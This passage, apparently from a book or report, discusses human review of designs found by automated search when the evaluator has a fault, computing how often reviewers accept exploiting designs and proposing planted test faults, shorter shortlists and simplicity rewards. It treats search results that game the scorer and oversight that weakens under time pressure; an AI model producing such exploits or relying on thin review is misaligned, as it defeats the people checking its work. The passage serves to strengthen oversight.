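Working down a ranked list is risky when the evaluator has a fault. Suppose the ten highest-scoring designs all exploit it, and a reviewer who examines them in order catches each exploit 80% of the time. The reviewer accepts the first design that seems genuine. If the misses are independent, the chance of accepting an exploit before reaching a real design is

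1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Even a reviewer who caught 99% of exploits would accept a false design about 10% of the time. It is much safer to stop at the first exploit, repair the evaluator and rescore every candidate. The mathematicians did roughly this when they restarted their experiments.

Managers can measure how many faults their reviewers catch. Airport security services insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them, and an engineering company could plant designs with known faults among the real candidates. If reviewers caught 17 out of 20 planted designs, their true detection rate would probably lie between 62 and 97%. That range is wide, but it would still be useful because most companies currently have no estimate.

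Shorter lists also help. Students in Xu and colleagues' study chose less accurately from 8 or 16 drones than from two, although the problems differed in other ways and a random guess is less likely to be right with more options. The researchers recommend limiting how many designs people see at once. Someone still has to draw up the shortlist. It would be better to include a few designs that work in different ways, along with the unlabelled human baseline, than to waste the reviewers' time with near-identical top scorers.

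The total time for a search should include review as well as setting up and repairing designs, as *System Evaluation and Red-Teaming* recommends. Suppose a search cuts design work from 200 hours to 20, but review grows from 40 hours to 120 because the result is unfamiliar. The total falls from 240 hours to 140, a saving of 42%, compared with 90% for design work alone. A company that skips the extra review to save more time accepts more risk, even if nobody has agreed to it.

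The pressure to skip human review will grow as redesign gets faster. Architect Labs' system could turn a change to Redwood's human-written specification into a new design on hardware within 48 hours, which leaves little time for a careful reading. Engineers can review only what has changed, if automated checks cover the rest. They can also search for designs that are easier to review. One mathematician let a run continue after it had found a good answer, to see "whether simpler ones might emerge". A search can also reward simplicity directly by subtracting a small penalty from a design's score for each line of code or each part. If a 100-line program scores 1% below a 5,000-line one, it may well be the better choice, since a person can read it in about a fiftieth of the time.
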